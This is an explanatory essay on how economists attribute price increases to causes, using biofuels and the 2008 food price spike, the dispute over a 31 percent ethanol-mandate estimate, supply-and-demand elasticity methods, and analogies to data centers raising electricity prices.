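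Headey and Fan also concluded that export bans and panic buying caused most of the rise in rice prices. There was no general shortage. Relative to its use and exports, Thailand, the largest exporter, held nearly twice as much rice as in the 1990s. But the Philippines bought its normal annual quota in the first four months of 2008, and Saudi Arabia's imports from Thailand rose by nearly 90 percent.

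It is less certain that biofuels caused the bans. According to Headey and Fan, India restricted rice exports because of a recent wheat shortage, which followed poor harvests and forced it to import 6 million tons of wheat in 2006. Wheat was expensive partly because of drought and Ukraine's export restrictions. A government either bans exports or doesn't, so a somewhat lower wheat price might have prevented the Indian ban or had no effect, and price data alone can't show which.

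Suppose, though, that Mitchell was right, and that rice would have stayed cheap without biofuels or without the export bans. Removing either one would then have prevented the entire rise, so each accounts for all of it. The Shapley value would assign half to each. Mitchell assigned all of it to biofuels, the first event in the chain, while someone who holds governments responsible for their own export policies might assign it all to the bans. The choice between these is a matter of convention, so better data won't resolve it. An estimate is more useful if it lists reactions such as export bans separately, so that readers can make the choice themselves. The same choice arises when companies stockpile memory chips because they fear a shortage.

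### Electricity prices near data centers

In September 2025 Bloomberg published an analysis of wholesale electricity prices at about 25,000 points on the American grid, known as nodes. The wholesale price is what generators are paid for electricity each hour. At some nodes near data centers, this price rose by as much as 267 percent between April 2020 and April 2025. Gadget Review's *Subsidizing the Trillionaires* reported that 70 percent of the increases were within 50 miles of major data center activity.

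Senator Elizabeth Warren soon used the figure for household electricity bills, saying that those of people near large data centers had gone up by as much as 267 percent. In a fact check for PolitiFact, *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?*, McCullough (2026) rated her claim "Mostly False" because wholesale power is only part of a household bill. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *One Affordability Battle After Another* (2026) correctly quoted the figure as a wholesale price and recommended that states consider a temporary moratorium on data centers.

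Even as a wholesale price increase, 267 percent is the total rise at the worst-affected nodes. Attributing it all to data centers is residual attribution without subtracting the effects of any other causes, whereas Mitchell at least subtracted those of energy prices and the dollar.

Many other influences have to be subtracted, starting with the choice of April 2020 as the base month, which makes any later month look expensive. The pandemic had closed much of the economy by then, and the *2020 State of the Markets Report* (2021) from FERC, the federal energy regulator, put the fall in electricity demand on the main regional grids at between 4 and 10 percent. In PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, energy prices in 2020 were the lowest since its markets opened in 1999, according to PR Newswire's *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets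 Competitive*.

Natural gas was also unusually cheap, and gas plants often set the wholesale price of power. The benchmark gas price averaged $1.81 per million British thermal units in the first half of 2020 (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, 2020). By April 2025 it had risen 89 percent, to $3.42 (American Gas Association, *Natural Gas Market Indicators*, 2025).

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that wholesale power prices rose in proportion to gas. Futurism's *AI Data Centers Are Skyrocketing Regular People's Energy Bills* cites Bloomberg's figure of a 125 percent increase for Baltimore, or 2.25 times the old price. Dividing by 1.89, the factor by which gas rose, leaves 1.19, so everything other than gas raised the price by 19 percent. At the node with the 267 percent increase, the same division leaves 94 percent. These remainders include the effects of data centers, the recovery from the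 pandemic, the weather, plant closures and crowded power lines. Power prices don't follow gas exactly, so the numbers could be well off, but they show how much omitting a single cause can matter.

The 50-mile finding doesn't include the share of all nodes that are within 50 miles of major data center activity. If that share is 70 percent, then 70 percent of the increases would be there even if data centers had no effect. The share could easily be high. USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* (2026) cites an estimate that 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of a data center, and a 50-mile radius covers a hundred times the area. The choice of sites can also hide some of data centers' effect on prices. Masley points out in the blog series *Data centers & electricity* that developers tend to build where power is cheap and the grid has room to spare.

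The map is more useful for comparing neighboring nodes. Gas prices and the pandemic affected whole regions, so they can't easily explain why prices rose much more at one node than at another 30 miles away. A congested power line can explain the difference, and a new data center may have caused the congestion. The map helps identify where this might have happened, but testing it would also require knowing when each data center opened and how prices changed at similar nodes without one.

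A later article about PJM also left other causes out. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive irreversible 76 percent electricity price spike* (2026) stated, citing the grid's independent market monitor, that data centers had directly caused a 75.5 percent increase in power costs. Wholesale power rose from $77.78 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2025 to $136.53 a year later, which is a 75.5 percent increase. The article therefore attributed the whole increase to data centers and none of it to the weather, although some of the local reports McCullough reviewed blamed that winter's high bills on abnormal cold as well as on data centers.

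## What is removed in the comparison: a buyer, its growth or a policy

Mitchell attributed most of the rise in food prices to "biofuels". To estimate that effect, an economist has to decide how much biofuel to include in the counterfactual. The economist could assume no biofuel at all, production that kept growing at its earlier pace, or no laws supporting biofuels, in which case companies would still have made some ethanol because it was profitable. Each choice removes a different quantity of maize demand and therefore gives a different price effect, even if everyone agrees on how the market works.

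### One model, several answers

*Biofuels and Grain Prices* (Rosegrant 2008) makes several of these comparisons with one model. Mark Rosegrant, then a division director at the International Food Policy Research Institute, prepared it as testimony for the US Senate in May 2008. The institute's model, IMPACT, simulates supply, demand and trade in farm commodities for 115 countries.

Rosegrant simulated grain prices from 2000 to 2007 twice, once with actual biofuel production and once with production growing only as fast as it had between 1990 and 2000. The gap between the two simulated prices in 2007 was 30 percent of the total rise since 2000 for grain on average, 39 percent for maize, 22 percent for wheat and 21 percent for rice. This comparison removes only the acceleration in biofuel growth after 2000. It leaves in place the biofuel production of 2000 and the slower growth that would have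 followed.

The other two comparisons used projected prices. If every country froze biofuel production at its 2007 level, maize would be 6 percent cheaper in 2010 than with continued growth, and 14 percent cheaper in 2015. If every country stopped making fuel from food crops after 2007, maize would be 20 percent cheaper in 2010, wheat 8 percent and cassava 14 percent. The freeze has a smaller effect because existing ethanol plants keep running. A price effect is measured from the lower price, so the growth in biofuel production after 2007 raises the 2010 maize price by about 6 percent, and all production of fuel from food crops raises it by 25 percent.

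Oil crops become 6 percent cheaper by 2015 under the freeze but only 1 percent cheaper under the moratorium, which seems odd because the moratorium removes more demand. Rosegrant did not explain the difference, so the figures for oil crops deserve less trust than those for maize.

Mitchell's World Bank paper cited the 30 and 39 percent as price effects, as if biofuels had made grain 30 percent and maize 39 percent more expensive. Rosegrant defined them as shares of the price increase. The chart in the testimony shows simulated grain prices on a scale from $100 to $160 per ton. Even if the price had risen by the full $60, 30 percent of the rise would be $18, and the price without the faster growth of biofuels would have been $142. That growth therefore made grain at most 13 percent more expensive in the model, less than half of what Mitchell's wording implies.

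None of the three comparisons removes a law. Production stops growing under the freeze and stops altogether under the moratorium, and a government could achieve either only with a ban. Repealing a requirement to use ethanol is a much weaker step, because fuel companies may want to keep buying it.

### When a mandate binds

A binding mandate requires more biofuel than fuel companies would have bought without it. Suppose the law requires 9 billion gallons of ethanol. If companies would have bought 10 billion anyway, the mandate doesn't bind, and repealing it changes neither ethanol production nor the price of maize that year. If they would have bought only 6 billion, the law adds 3 billion gallons, and its effect on the price of maize is the effect of those 3 billion. The other 6 billion also make maize more expensive, but companies would have bought them without the law.

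The quantity that companies would have bought depends first on the price of oil. *The Theory of Biofuel Policy and Food Grain Prices* (Drabik 2011) works out what ethanol is worth to drivers who care only about the cost per mile. A gallon of ethanol takes a car about 70 percent as far as a gallon of gasoline, but both fuels are taxed the same amount per gallon. If gasoline costs $3.00 before a tax of 40 cents, drivers will pay up to 70 percent of $3.40 for a gallon of ethanol, or $2.38. That leaves the seller $1.98 after the tax. With the 51-cent tax credit that blenders received in 2008, ethanol can sell for $2.49. When oil is expensive enough, the price covers the cost of making ethanol even without a mandate.

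Refiners also used ethanol to add oxygen to gasoline, which the Clean Air Act of 1990 required in some areas. Many had used an additive called MTBE for this, but they switched to ethanol after states banned MTBE. They would have needed this ethanol even if it hadn't been a cheap fuel and Congress had never passed the Renewable Fuel Standard.

Small changes in the price of ethanol can have a large effect on the price of maize. A bushel yields about 2.8 gallons of ethanol. If the 30 percent of the bushel that comes back as animal feed sells at the price of maize, each extra cent per gallon lets a distillery pay about 4 cents more per bushel. A credit of 51 cents per gallon could then raise the price of maize by as much as $2 a bushel.

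The actual effect is usually smaller, because some of the support only makes up for losses. Suppose ethanol would sell for $1.50 without any policy, but even the first gallon costs $1.90 to make. The first 40 cents of the credit, which economists call "water" in the policy, make production possible but don't affect the price of maize. The remaining 11 cents raise it by about 44 cents a bushel. Drabik estimated that American ethanol policies, taken together, raised the price of maize by 26 to 45 percent between 2008 and 2011, much less than the support for ethanol alone would suggest.

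The words "taken together" matter because the policies overlap. If either the tax credit or the mandate alone would have kept ethanol production at 9 billion gallons, repealing just one changes nothing, but repealing both might cut production a lot. Someone who removes one law at a time would conclude that neither had any effect. Drabik also pointed out that when the mandate sets the price of ethanol, adding a tax credit mostly makes blended fuel cheaper, which encourages people to burn more gasoline.

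Other economists thought policy mattered less. Drabik cites work from 2008 and 2009 in which Abbott and colleagues attributed to policy only 25 percent of biofuels' contribution to the price rise. If that share applied to Rosegrant's 39 percent for maize, policy would account for about 10 percent of the increase. This is only a rough illustration, since the two figures come from different methods, but it shows how much smaller an estimate can be when it measures the effect of biofuel policy instead of all biofuels.

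A mandate can also bind in one year and not in another. The tradeable credits that companies use to prove compliance should be almost worthless if companies would have bought the ethanol anyway, so a high credit price is a sign that the mandate binds. Americans burned less gasoline than forecasters had expected, so the requirement for conventional biofuel passed the 10 percent limit on ethanol in 2013, and Gerveni and colleagues found that the cost of compliance then rose sharply. The mandate now constrained companies that would have met it anyway in a year of expensive oil. An estimate of its effect in 2008 is therefore a poor guide to its effect in 2013, or to what waiving it would do after a bad harvest.

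### What the EPA attributed to the law

Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to report every three years on the environmental effects of the Renewable Fuel Standard. According to EPA's *Notice of the Final Biofuels and the Environment* (2025), the agency's 2018 report found that damage from changes in land use was probably due "at least in part" to the standard and the crops grown for biofuel. The agency couldn't yet say how much of the growth in biofuels the standard had caused.

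EPA's third report, *Biofuels and the Environment* (January 2025), included what the agency called an attribution analysis, meant to separate the law's effect from those of market forces and other policies. The report concluded that this effect varied over time, and that the law had "a modest positive effect on biofuel production and consumption". The law's harm to the environment was therefore also modest, while the biofuel industry as a whole had more significant effects. Although the report is about the environment, the same reasoning applies to food prices. If the law added only a little ethanol, that ethanol can have raised maize prices only a little.

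Some data in the agency's draft seem to have shown that the law had no effect on domestic corn ethanol production. Growth Energy's *Comments on EPA Third Triennial Report of Biofuels and the Environment* (2023) welcomed this finding, along with the finding that other factors explained much of the growth in ethanol. Growth Energy is an ethanol trade group, so it had a reason to pick out these passages. Another trade group, the Renewable Fuels Association, praised the attempt to separate the law's effects from the industry's, but complained that the draft had quantified them only for corn ethanol. The law also covers biodiesel and other fuels.

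A small estimate of the law's effect helps the ethanol industry when critics blame the law for plowed-up grassland or expensive food. But if the law hardly increased ethanol production, it also did little for the farmers and distillers it was meant to support.

The law also required the agency to consult the Department of Agriculture. Tom Vilsack, the outgoing secretary, wrote to the Speaker of the House on January 17, 2025 that his department didn't concur with the report. He complained of "critical omissions in the document and overreach in the analyses presented", according to Biofuels Digest's *EPA publishes third RFS impact report but USDA disagrees with assessment* (2025). EHS Daily Advisor's *Outgoing U.S. Ag Chief Critical of EPA Biofuel Report* says the omission he named was the law's effect on greenhouse gases, which the agency hadn't studied. The objection to the report's coverage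 is fair, since reducing emissions was one purpose of the law, but it doesn't bear on how much ethanol the law was responsible for.

### The dispute over a 31 percent effect

Three years earlier, *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (Lark, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) had estimated much larger effects. It found that the law had raised the price of maize by about 31 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 70 percent, and the prices of soybeans and wheat by 19 and 20 percent. The paper focused on how the higher prices affected land, water and emissions, and its most publicized finding was that corn ethanol is probably worse for the climate than gasoline.

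Their counterfactual removes only the 2007 enlargement of the law, so Americans use as much ethanol as the 2005 version required, roughly what refiners needed to replace MTBE. On average, this was 5.5 billion gallons a year less than the enlarged law required. Making 5.5 billion gallons takes almost 2 billion bushels of maize, or 1.3 billion after subtracting the portion that returns to the market as animal feed. They estimated the effect of this extra demand on prices with a statistical model that closely follows earlier work by Carter, Rausser and Smith.

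The result combines the claim that each additional billion gallons of ethanol raises the price of maize by about 5.6 percent with the separate claim that the law caused all 5.5 billion gallons. If the law caused only 2 billion, and companies would have bought the rest anyway, the law's effect on the price falls to about 11 percent under the same model of the maize market.

Farzad Taheripour and six colleagues mainly disputed the second claim. In *Taheripour et al. Comments on Lark et al. 2022 RFS Study*, they objected that the 5.5 billion gallons were only the average gap between the targets of two laws, and that nobody had estimated ethanol use without the second law. In a later response, which Growth Energy made public in *DOE Scientists Release Comments Citing Inaccuracies and Misrepresentations from Lark Study* (2022), they added that ethanol production was already profitable before Congress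 enlarged the law. Production might well have kept growing without that change.

In *Reply to Taheripour et al*, Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) answered that their baseline already included the ethanol that replaced MTBE. They also cited Carter and colleagues' argument that ethanol had not been cheap enough for companies to use more of it without the 2007 law. But they wrote that their results reflect greater demand for corn ethanol "in general, regardless of the source".

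Lark and colleagues have the better case on MTBE. USDA's *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022) repeated the objection eight months later, but a baseline that includes the ethanol that replaced MTBE doesn't attribute that ethanol to the law. Their case is weaker on oil prices and the tax credit. Their original paper acknowledged that the credit, or ethanol's improved competitiveness, might have contributed to ethanol's growth. Their 31 percent is best read as the price effect of 5.5 billion gallons of ethanol, which is the price effect of the law only if the mandate was binding for all of those gallons.

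Some of the other objections were about how they had calculated the price effect:

- Taheripour and colleagues pointed out that the price effect came from the crop years 2006 to 2010, when maize prices were rising fast, while the changes in land use were for 2008 to 2016. Lark and colleagues replied that what matters is the price compared with the counterfactual, not its change from year to year, and that including the later years would have given a somewhat larger effect. This answers the charge that they had picked a favorable period, although using the same years throughout would have been cleaner.
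- Taheripour and colleagues also objected to comparing actual prices with modeled ones. If a model predicts 5 percent too little even with the law in place, that 5 percent counts as an effect of the law. Lark and colleagues had presented the use of actual prices as an advantage, because it requires fewer assumptions. It is harmless if the counterfactual keeps each year's unexplained shocks, such as a bad harvest, since these then cancel out.
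- The model treats the United States largely as a closed economy, according to Taheripour and colleagues, although the country exports about 17 percent of its maize and a much larger share of its soybeans and wheat. Foreign buyers and growers who respond to the price would make the effect smaller.

*Inconsistencies in domestic land use change study* (Alarcon Falconi, Kazemiparkouhi and colleagues, 2022) reported that the price of maize was almost uncorrelated with the amount used for ethanol between 2006 and 2021, but closely followed the price of crude oil between 1991 and 2016. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Falconi et al*, called these observations correct but irrelevant, because their own counterfactual removes the law and leaves everything else as it was. They are right that the first correlation is irrelevant, because maize can become cheaper after good harvests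 and still cost more than it would have without ethanol.

The correlation with oil is harder to dismiss. If only the law changes, oil stays expensive, which makes ethanol attractive to fuel companies. But the counterfactual holds ethanol at the volumes Congress chose in 2005, regardless of the oil price. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much more ethanol refiners would have wanted at the oil prices of 2008 or 2011, and on whether distillers would have built the plants without a guaranteed market, neither of which can be determined from the price of maize.

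Even the law's share of the price increase became a dispute about definitions. Lark and colleagues wrote in their reply to Taheripour that maize was 77 percent more expensive in 2006–2010 than in 2001–2005, and that they attributed less than half of this increase to the law. If the earlier price is 100, the later one is 177. If the law raised the price by 31 percent, maize would have cost 135 without it, so the law accounts for 42 of the 77 points, or 54 percent. Dividing 31 by 77 gives 40 percent, but the 31 percent is relative to 135 and the 77 percent is relative to 100. Dividing the logarithm of 1.31 by the logarithm of 1.77 gives 47 percent.

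Both sides had relevant connections. The National Wildlife Federation, a vocal critic of the mandate, partly funded the study by Lark and colleagues, according to Bloomberg's *Ethanol Less Green Than Gas, Study Funded by Biofuel Critics Says* (2022). Axios' *Ethanol is worse for climate change than gasoline, new report says* (2022) named the US Department of Energy as another funder. The federation then said in *Biden Administration, Congress Must Promote Real Climate Solutions, ‘Prioritize Communities Over Commodities’* that the law had "artificially inflated corn prices by 30 percent", leaving out the caveats about the tax credit and other causes.

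Growth Energy gave the critics a platform and attached a report by EH&E, apparently Alarcon Falconi's consulting firm, to its comments on the EPA's draft. Some of Taheripour's colleagues worked at Argonne National Laboratory, which belongs to the Department of Energy, so the department had links to both sides. Biofuels Digest's *RFA wary of EPA’s triennial RFS report to Congress* says the Renewable Fuels Association objected that one of Lark's co-authors had peer-reviewed the EPA report, which mentioned the team's work at least 65 times. The EPA's contractor had screened all nine reviewers for conflicts of interest. These ties are a reason to check the work carefully, but the main objection, that nobody had estimated how much ethanol the law added, is sound no matter who published it.

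### Removing AI, data centers or a tax exemption

No law requires anyone to buy AI computing, so AI has no exact counterpart to the ethanol mandate. Anyone estimating AI's effect on electricity prices still has to choose what to remove from the comparison. Data centers also store photographs, stream video and run payrolls, and they were growing before the AI boom. There is no sharp line between AI and other computing, since a company may run a chatbot and rank advertisements on the same processors.

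In this invented example, data centers in one region draw 10 gigawatts, up from 5 in 2022. At their earlier pace of growth, they would have reached 7 by now. AI accounts for 4 of the 10 gigawatts. The state exempts data center equipment from sales tax, and without the exemption companies would have built 1 gigawatt somewhere else. Wholesale power costs $60 per megawatt-hour, and each gigawatt of data centers has added $1 to that price.

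| What the comparison removes | Gigawatts removed | Price without it | Price effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centers | 10 | $50 | 20% |
| All growth since 2022 | 5 | $55 | 9% |
| AI computing | 4 | $56 | 7% |
| Growth beyond the earlier pace | 3 | $57 | 5% |
| AI computing, if others would have used half of its power | 2 | $58 | 3% |
| The tax exemption | 1 | $59 | 2% |

Every row describes the same grid on the same day, but the largest effect is twelve times the smallest. A headline could attribute almost any of these effects to "AI data centers". The fourth row corresponds to Rosegrant's comparison for 2000 to 2007, and the last row to the question of what a biofuel law did.

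Published estimates for AI differ in what they remove. The Dallas Fed economists removed all data centers, whatever their computers were used for, while Goldman Sachs and Michelle Bowman gave figures for AI. Mehrotra and Waugh in effect removed everything that had interrupted the long decline in electronics prices.

Removing public support, like removing the mandate, affects demand only if the policy changed what companies did. If a company would have built in the same place without a tax exemption, the exemption saves it money but does not change the demand for power. If the exemption did attract the data center, its effect depends on where the project would otherwise have gone. Moving a project from one state to another can noticeably raise power prices in the new region and ease them in the old one. It barely affects the price of memory chips (DRAM), because companies buy them on a world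 market and need the same quantity wherever they build.

### What else would have used the chips, power and money

The fifth row of the table allows for other buyers. If AI companies had never asked for the 4 gigawatts, some of the power might have gone to a factory that was waiting for a grid connection. A comparison that leaves the power unused therefore attributes too much of the price increase to AI. Without the prospect of selling to data centers, generating companies might also have closed some old plants earlier and put off building new ones, so the grid might have had less power to sell. Urbanchuk raised the same problem with Mitchell's simulation of wheat planting.

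It therefore matters whether the comparison assumes that AI demand disappears suddenly or that it never arrives. If AI companies stopped buying memory tomorrow, the factories would still be there, and manufacturers would turn much of their capacity to chips for PCs and phones, so prices could fall very far. If the AI boom had never happened, manufacturers would probably have built fewer production lines, and memory would be cheaper than it is now but perhaps not as cheap as after a sudden collapse in demand. The first comparison resembles Rosegrant's moratorium, and a phone maker can use it to judge what to expect if the boom ends. The second is better suited to explaining how prices reached their current level.

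Money is the hardest of the three to trace. The companies that build data centers could have returned the cash to shareholders, who might have spent it on houses or cars. They could also have built warehouses or chip plants for other customers, which also need land, electricity and construction workers. Each of these uses would have raised some prices, though not necessarily the same ones. An economist studying a single market can often ignore this, because only a small part of the money would have gone back into that market. It matters much more when estimating AI's contribution to overall inflation, because the money may otherwise have been spent on something else.

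## Estimates from how supply and demand respond to price

After deciding how much demand to remove, an economist must estimate how far the price would fall without it. Lark and colleagues multiplied 5.5 billion gallons of ethanol by a price effect of about 5.6 percent per billion gallons. Economists can also calculate this kind of price effect from the elasticities of supply and demand. The calculation is simple, but the elasticities are hard to estimate, and small errors in them change the answer a lot.

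### From a quantity to a price effect

A new buyer pushes the price up until extra supply and cutbacks by existing buyers make enough room. As a percentage of the market, each 1 percent on the price makes room equal to the supply elasticity plus the demand elasticity without its minus sign. This gives

price effect ≈ demand shift / (supply elasticity + |demand elasticity|),

where the demand shift is the new buyer's purchases as a percentage of the market, and the bars remove the minus sign.

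*Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities* (Roberts and Schlenker, 2013) used this reasoning to estimate what American ethanol did to world food prices. It treated maize, wheat, rice and soybeans, which supply about 75 percent of the calories in world food production, as one market measured in calories. *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities* (Berry, Roberts and Schlenker, 2012) estimated this market's supply elasticity at 0.11 and its demand elasticity at −0.05.

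The demand shift comes from the 2009 fuel rules, which required about 11 billion gallons of ethanol, replacing roughly 8 percent of American gasoline. At 2.6 gallons per bushel, that much ethanol takes 4.23 billion bushels of maize, about a third of the 2007 American crop and about 5 percent of the world's calories from the four staples. Dividing this 5 percent by the combined sizes of the supply and demand elasticities (0.11 + 0.05) gives a price increase of about 31 percent, which Berry and colleagues round to 30. At the higher price, farmers grow about 3.4 percent more, and people and animals eat about 1.6 percent less.

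This assumes that none of the maize returns to the market as animal feed. In their 2010 working paper, Roberts and Schlenker wrote that up to a third of the calories may come back this way, though nutritionists disagree about how good the feed is. If a third does come back, the net shift is 3.3 percent and the price effect is about 20 percent.

The answer depends heavily on the elasticities:

| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Price effect if no feed comes back | Price effect if a third comes back |
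|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | −0.05 | 31% | 21% |
| 0.22 | −0.05 | 19% | 12% |
| 0.11 | −0.10 | 24% | 16% |
| 0.22 | −0.10 | 16% | 10% |
| 0.055 | −0.025 | 63% | 42% |

Doubling the supply elasticity changes the estimated price effect more than doubling the demand elasticity, because the supply elasticity is larger to begin with. Raising it from 0.11 to 0.22 lowers the estimate from 31 percent to 19 percent, even though farmers hardly respond to price at either value.

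The formula is also an approximation that works best for small shifts. If the two elasticities stay the same at every price, the exact price rise is 36 percent instead of the formula's 31. This difference is small compared with those in the table, but it grows quickly for bigger shifts.

The comparison removes all 11 billion gallons, so it estimates the price effect of the whole American ethanol industry at that size, not necessarily the effect of the mandate.

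### Why raw prices and quantities mislead

Supply and demand both keep changing, so researchers can't find the elasticities just by comparing how much the world ate when food was expensive and when it was cheap. Suppose incomes in Asia grow, people buy more meat, and the price of grain rises by 10 percent while consumption rises by 1 percent. Dividing the change in consumption by the change in price gives a demand elasticity of +0.1, as if people ate more because food had become expensive. Without the higher incomes, the same price rise might have cut consumption by half a percent.

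Estimates of supply have the same problem. Roberts and Schlenker give the example of soybean rust, a fungus that first appeared in the United States in 2004. The fungicides against it are expensive, so some farmers planted maize the next season instead. Traders expected this, so the price of soybeans for future delivery rose. In the data, a high soybean price therefore coincides with a small soybean area. An economist who didn't know about the fungus would conclude that farmers barely respond to price, or even plant less when it rises.

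Both mistakes make the elasticities look too small, which makes the price effect look too big. When Roberts and Schlenker fitted curves to the raw data without any correction, they got 0.016 for supply and −0.017 for demand. The formula gives a price effect of more than 150 percent with those values. The usual approach in agricultural economics, which corrects for this year's surprises but not for changes that traders saw coming, gave them about 60 percent. Most of the difference between 150 percent and 30 percent comes from how they handled the same data, so an elasticity from an old regression can be worse than a reasonable guess.

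### Using the weather to separate supply from demand

The solution is an instrumental variable, something that shifts one side of a market but not the other. Philip Wright introduced the method in 1928 and used the weather to estimate demand. A drought in Iowa shrinks the harvest but doesn't make people in Cairo want less bread. If they buy less that year, the price is the reason. If bad weather pushes the price 10 percent above trend and consumption falls 0.5 percent below trend, the demand elasticity is −0.05.

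Roberts and Schlenker's new idea was to use last year's weather to estimate how supply responds to price. When drought cuts a harvest, merchants sell grain from their stocks, leaving less for the following year. This raises the futures price, which is the price traders agree today for next year's harvest, and farmers plant more. Last year's drought doesn't directly affect the new crop, so if farmers produce more, they are probably responding to the price. If the drought raises the futures price by 10 percent and farmers then produce 1.1 percent more than the trend, after allowing for the new season's weather, the supply elasticity is 0.11.

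For each crop, they fitted a trend to yield per hectare in each country that grew at least 1 percent of the world's output, and treated departures from the trend as the effect of weather. They converted these departures into calories and added them up worldwide. The harvest data came from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and began in 1961. The 2010 paper stopped at 2003, the last year with data on changes in stocks, which left only 43 annual observations. Most prices came from the futures exchange in Chicago.

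The working paper's estimates ranged from 0.08 to 0.13 for supply and from −0.05 to −0.08 for demand, depending mainly on how flexible the trend was. The estimates were similar whether they used prices from a year before the harvest or from March, when most farmers in the northern hemisphere decide what to plant. According to Berry and colleagues, a later version gave 0.086 to 0.114 for supply, −0.028 to −0.067 for demand, and price effects of 29 to 39 percent before subtracting feed.

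The published paper's estimate is a 20 percent price increase, assuming a third of the grain returns as feed, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 14 to 35 percent. The interval extends much further up than down because the formula divides by the sum of the elasticities. If that sum is 0.16, a 5 percent shift raises the price by 31 percent. The increase would be 45 percent if the true sum were 0.11, but 24 percent if it were 0.21. An economist who reports only a central estimate does not show that a very large effect is harder to rule out than a very small one.

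A price effect of 20 to 30 percent is large, but it explains only part of the increase between 2006 and 2008, when maize went from about $2 a bushel to almost $8 and the other staples rose by similar amounts. If a price quadruples and ethanol made it 20 to 30 percent higher than it would have been, ethanol accounts for 22 to 31 percent of the increase. Roberts and Schlenker also concluded that other causes had probably played a larger role. Mitchell's inputs implied that biofuels had made food 63 percent more expensive. Some of the gap arises because he included European biodiesel and the export bans. The rest probably comes from other causes that he did not subtract from the total increase.

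### Calories, yields, land and time

Adding up crops by calories is convenient but crude, since people don't eat animal feed in place of rice. Roberts and Schlenker argued that switching between crops by some buyers, such as feedlots and food processors, is enough to keep the prices moving together. They also tested whether bad harvests of maize and soybeans affected prices differently from bad harvests of wheat and rice, and found no evidence that they did. Weighting the crops by price instead of calories hardly changed the results.

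These estimates are good for the average price of staples but less useful for a single crop, because transport costs and trade barriers can separate the markets, as happened in the rice panic of 2008. The effect on the price of maize, the crop that ethanol plants buy, could well be larger than the effect on the average.

Yields may not measure only the weather, because farmers might use more fertilizer when prices are high. The yield would then partly depend on the price it is supposed to explain. But high prices tend to last for several years, while yields above the trend mostly don't. High prices also affect farmers everywhere, yet good years in one major producing country don't coincide with good years in others. When Roberts and Schlenker used actual temperature and rainfall instead of yields, one version gave similar elasticities, but the others were less stable. Their weather model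 worked well for the United States and badly for China and Thailand.

Berry and colleagues also considered that pests or new technology might affect several harvests in a row. They used only the part of each country's yields that the futures price, planted area and fertilizer price could not predict. The elasticities stayed at about 0.11 and −0.05.

Roberts and Schlenker found that farmers respond to high prices mainly by planting more land. They estimated that a 30 percent price rise would add 2 percent to the world area of the four crops, or about 30 million acres. The more easily farmers can find new land, the less ethanol raises food prices, but the more forest and grassland they convert to crops. Both effects can be small only if yields rise with prices or people readily eat less.

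The estimates allow for some increase in yields when prices rise. The elasticity of planted area was only 0.06 to 0.07, a little more than half the supply elasticity. Roberts and Schlenker attributed the gap to high-yield countries, like the United States, expanding their planted area the most when prices rise. Extra fertilizer could also explain part of the gap.

Roberts and Schlenker gave their weakest answer to the objection that farmers can increase supply more over a longer period. Their supply elasticity describes what farmers do in the year after a bad harvest, when many of them probably expect the high price to fade. A fuel mandate lasts much longer and gives farmers a better reason to clear land and buy machinery. If the supply elasticity over ten years were 0.22, the price effect would fall from 31 to 19 percent. Roberts and Schlenker argued that futures prices would have reflected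 ethanol's growth soon after the 2005 law, before most of the distilleries existed. This may be true, but it concerns when the price rises, not how much more farmers can grow after a decade. Their estimate therefore probably overstates the policy's lasting effect.

### What explains the spread in 157 estimates

Many other economists have used models to estimate how ethanol affects the price of maize. Condon, Klemick and Wolverton (2015), in *Impacts of ethanol policy on corn prices*, collected 157 estimates from 29 studies published between 2007 and 2014. The estimates ranged from no effect to more than 80 percent.

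Much of this range arises because the studies examined different amounts of ethanol. Condon and colleagues therefore divided each price effect by the number of gallons added or removed in that study. They concluded that one billion more gallons of ethanol in 2015 would raise the price of maize by 3 to 4 percent, and by less in later years.

Their 2013 version, which covered 19 studies and 83 estimates, shows how much the scaling narrows the range of estimates. Tyner and colleagues had estimated price effects between 7 and 71 percent, depending on the price of oil and the type of subsidy, but per billion gallons their estimates all lie between 3.4 and 4.8 percent. With oil at $40 a barrel, their model produced no ethanol without the mandate, so the law added 15 billion gallons. In a 2010 EPA study, companies would have made 12 billion gallons anyway, so the law added only 2.7 billion and raised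 the price of maize by 3 to 8 percent. These studies disagreed mostly about how much ethanol the law was responsible for, and less about farming.

Even after scaling, the average estimates of different studies ran from close to zero to about 8 percent per billion gallons. Condon and colleagues used a regression to find out which features of the studies went together with high or low estimates:

- Models of the whole economy gave price effects about 2 percentage points lower per billion gallons than models of one or a few markets. They usually assume that supply responds more strongly.
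- Counting the feed that distilleries sell lowered the effect by a little more than 1 point.
- Looking ten years further ahead lowered it by 1.7 points, probably because most modelers expected yields to keep improving.
- Adding 10 billion gallons of other biofuels, which compete for the same land, raised it by about 0.9 points.

The price of oil made no clear difference once the amount of ethanol was accounted for. Together, these features explained only about 40 percent of the variation that remained after scaling.

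The agreement around 3 or 4 percent is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests. In the 2013 collection, only Roberts and Schlenker estimated their own elasticities from data. The others simulated markets with elasticities chosen by the modelers or taken from earlier work, and some research groups used versions of the same model. If most modelers assume that farmers respond fairly strongly to price, the average estimated price effect will be modest even if farmers actually respond weakly.

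The average is still a useful check on other estimates. At 3 to 4 percent per billion gallons, the 5.5 billion gallons in Lark and colleagues' study would raise the price of maize by about 17 to 22 percent, compared with their estimate of 31 percent. That range is well within their wide confidence interval. Their multiplier also came from 2006 to 2010, when farmers and buyers had little time to adjust.

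Estimated price effects are much larger when the change is sudden. The 2013 version also reviewed six studies of sudden changes, four of which estimated how much maize prices would fall if the government waived the mandate during a drought. On average, one billion gallons changed the price by 8.65 percent, compared with 2.9 percent in the long-run studies. The short-run average includes a study of a rather extreme scenario, in which the government imposes a mandate of 11 billion gallons without warning and prices rise by between 54 and 383 percent. Without that study, the average is 7.65 percent.

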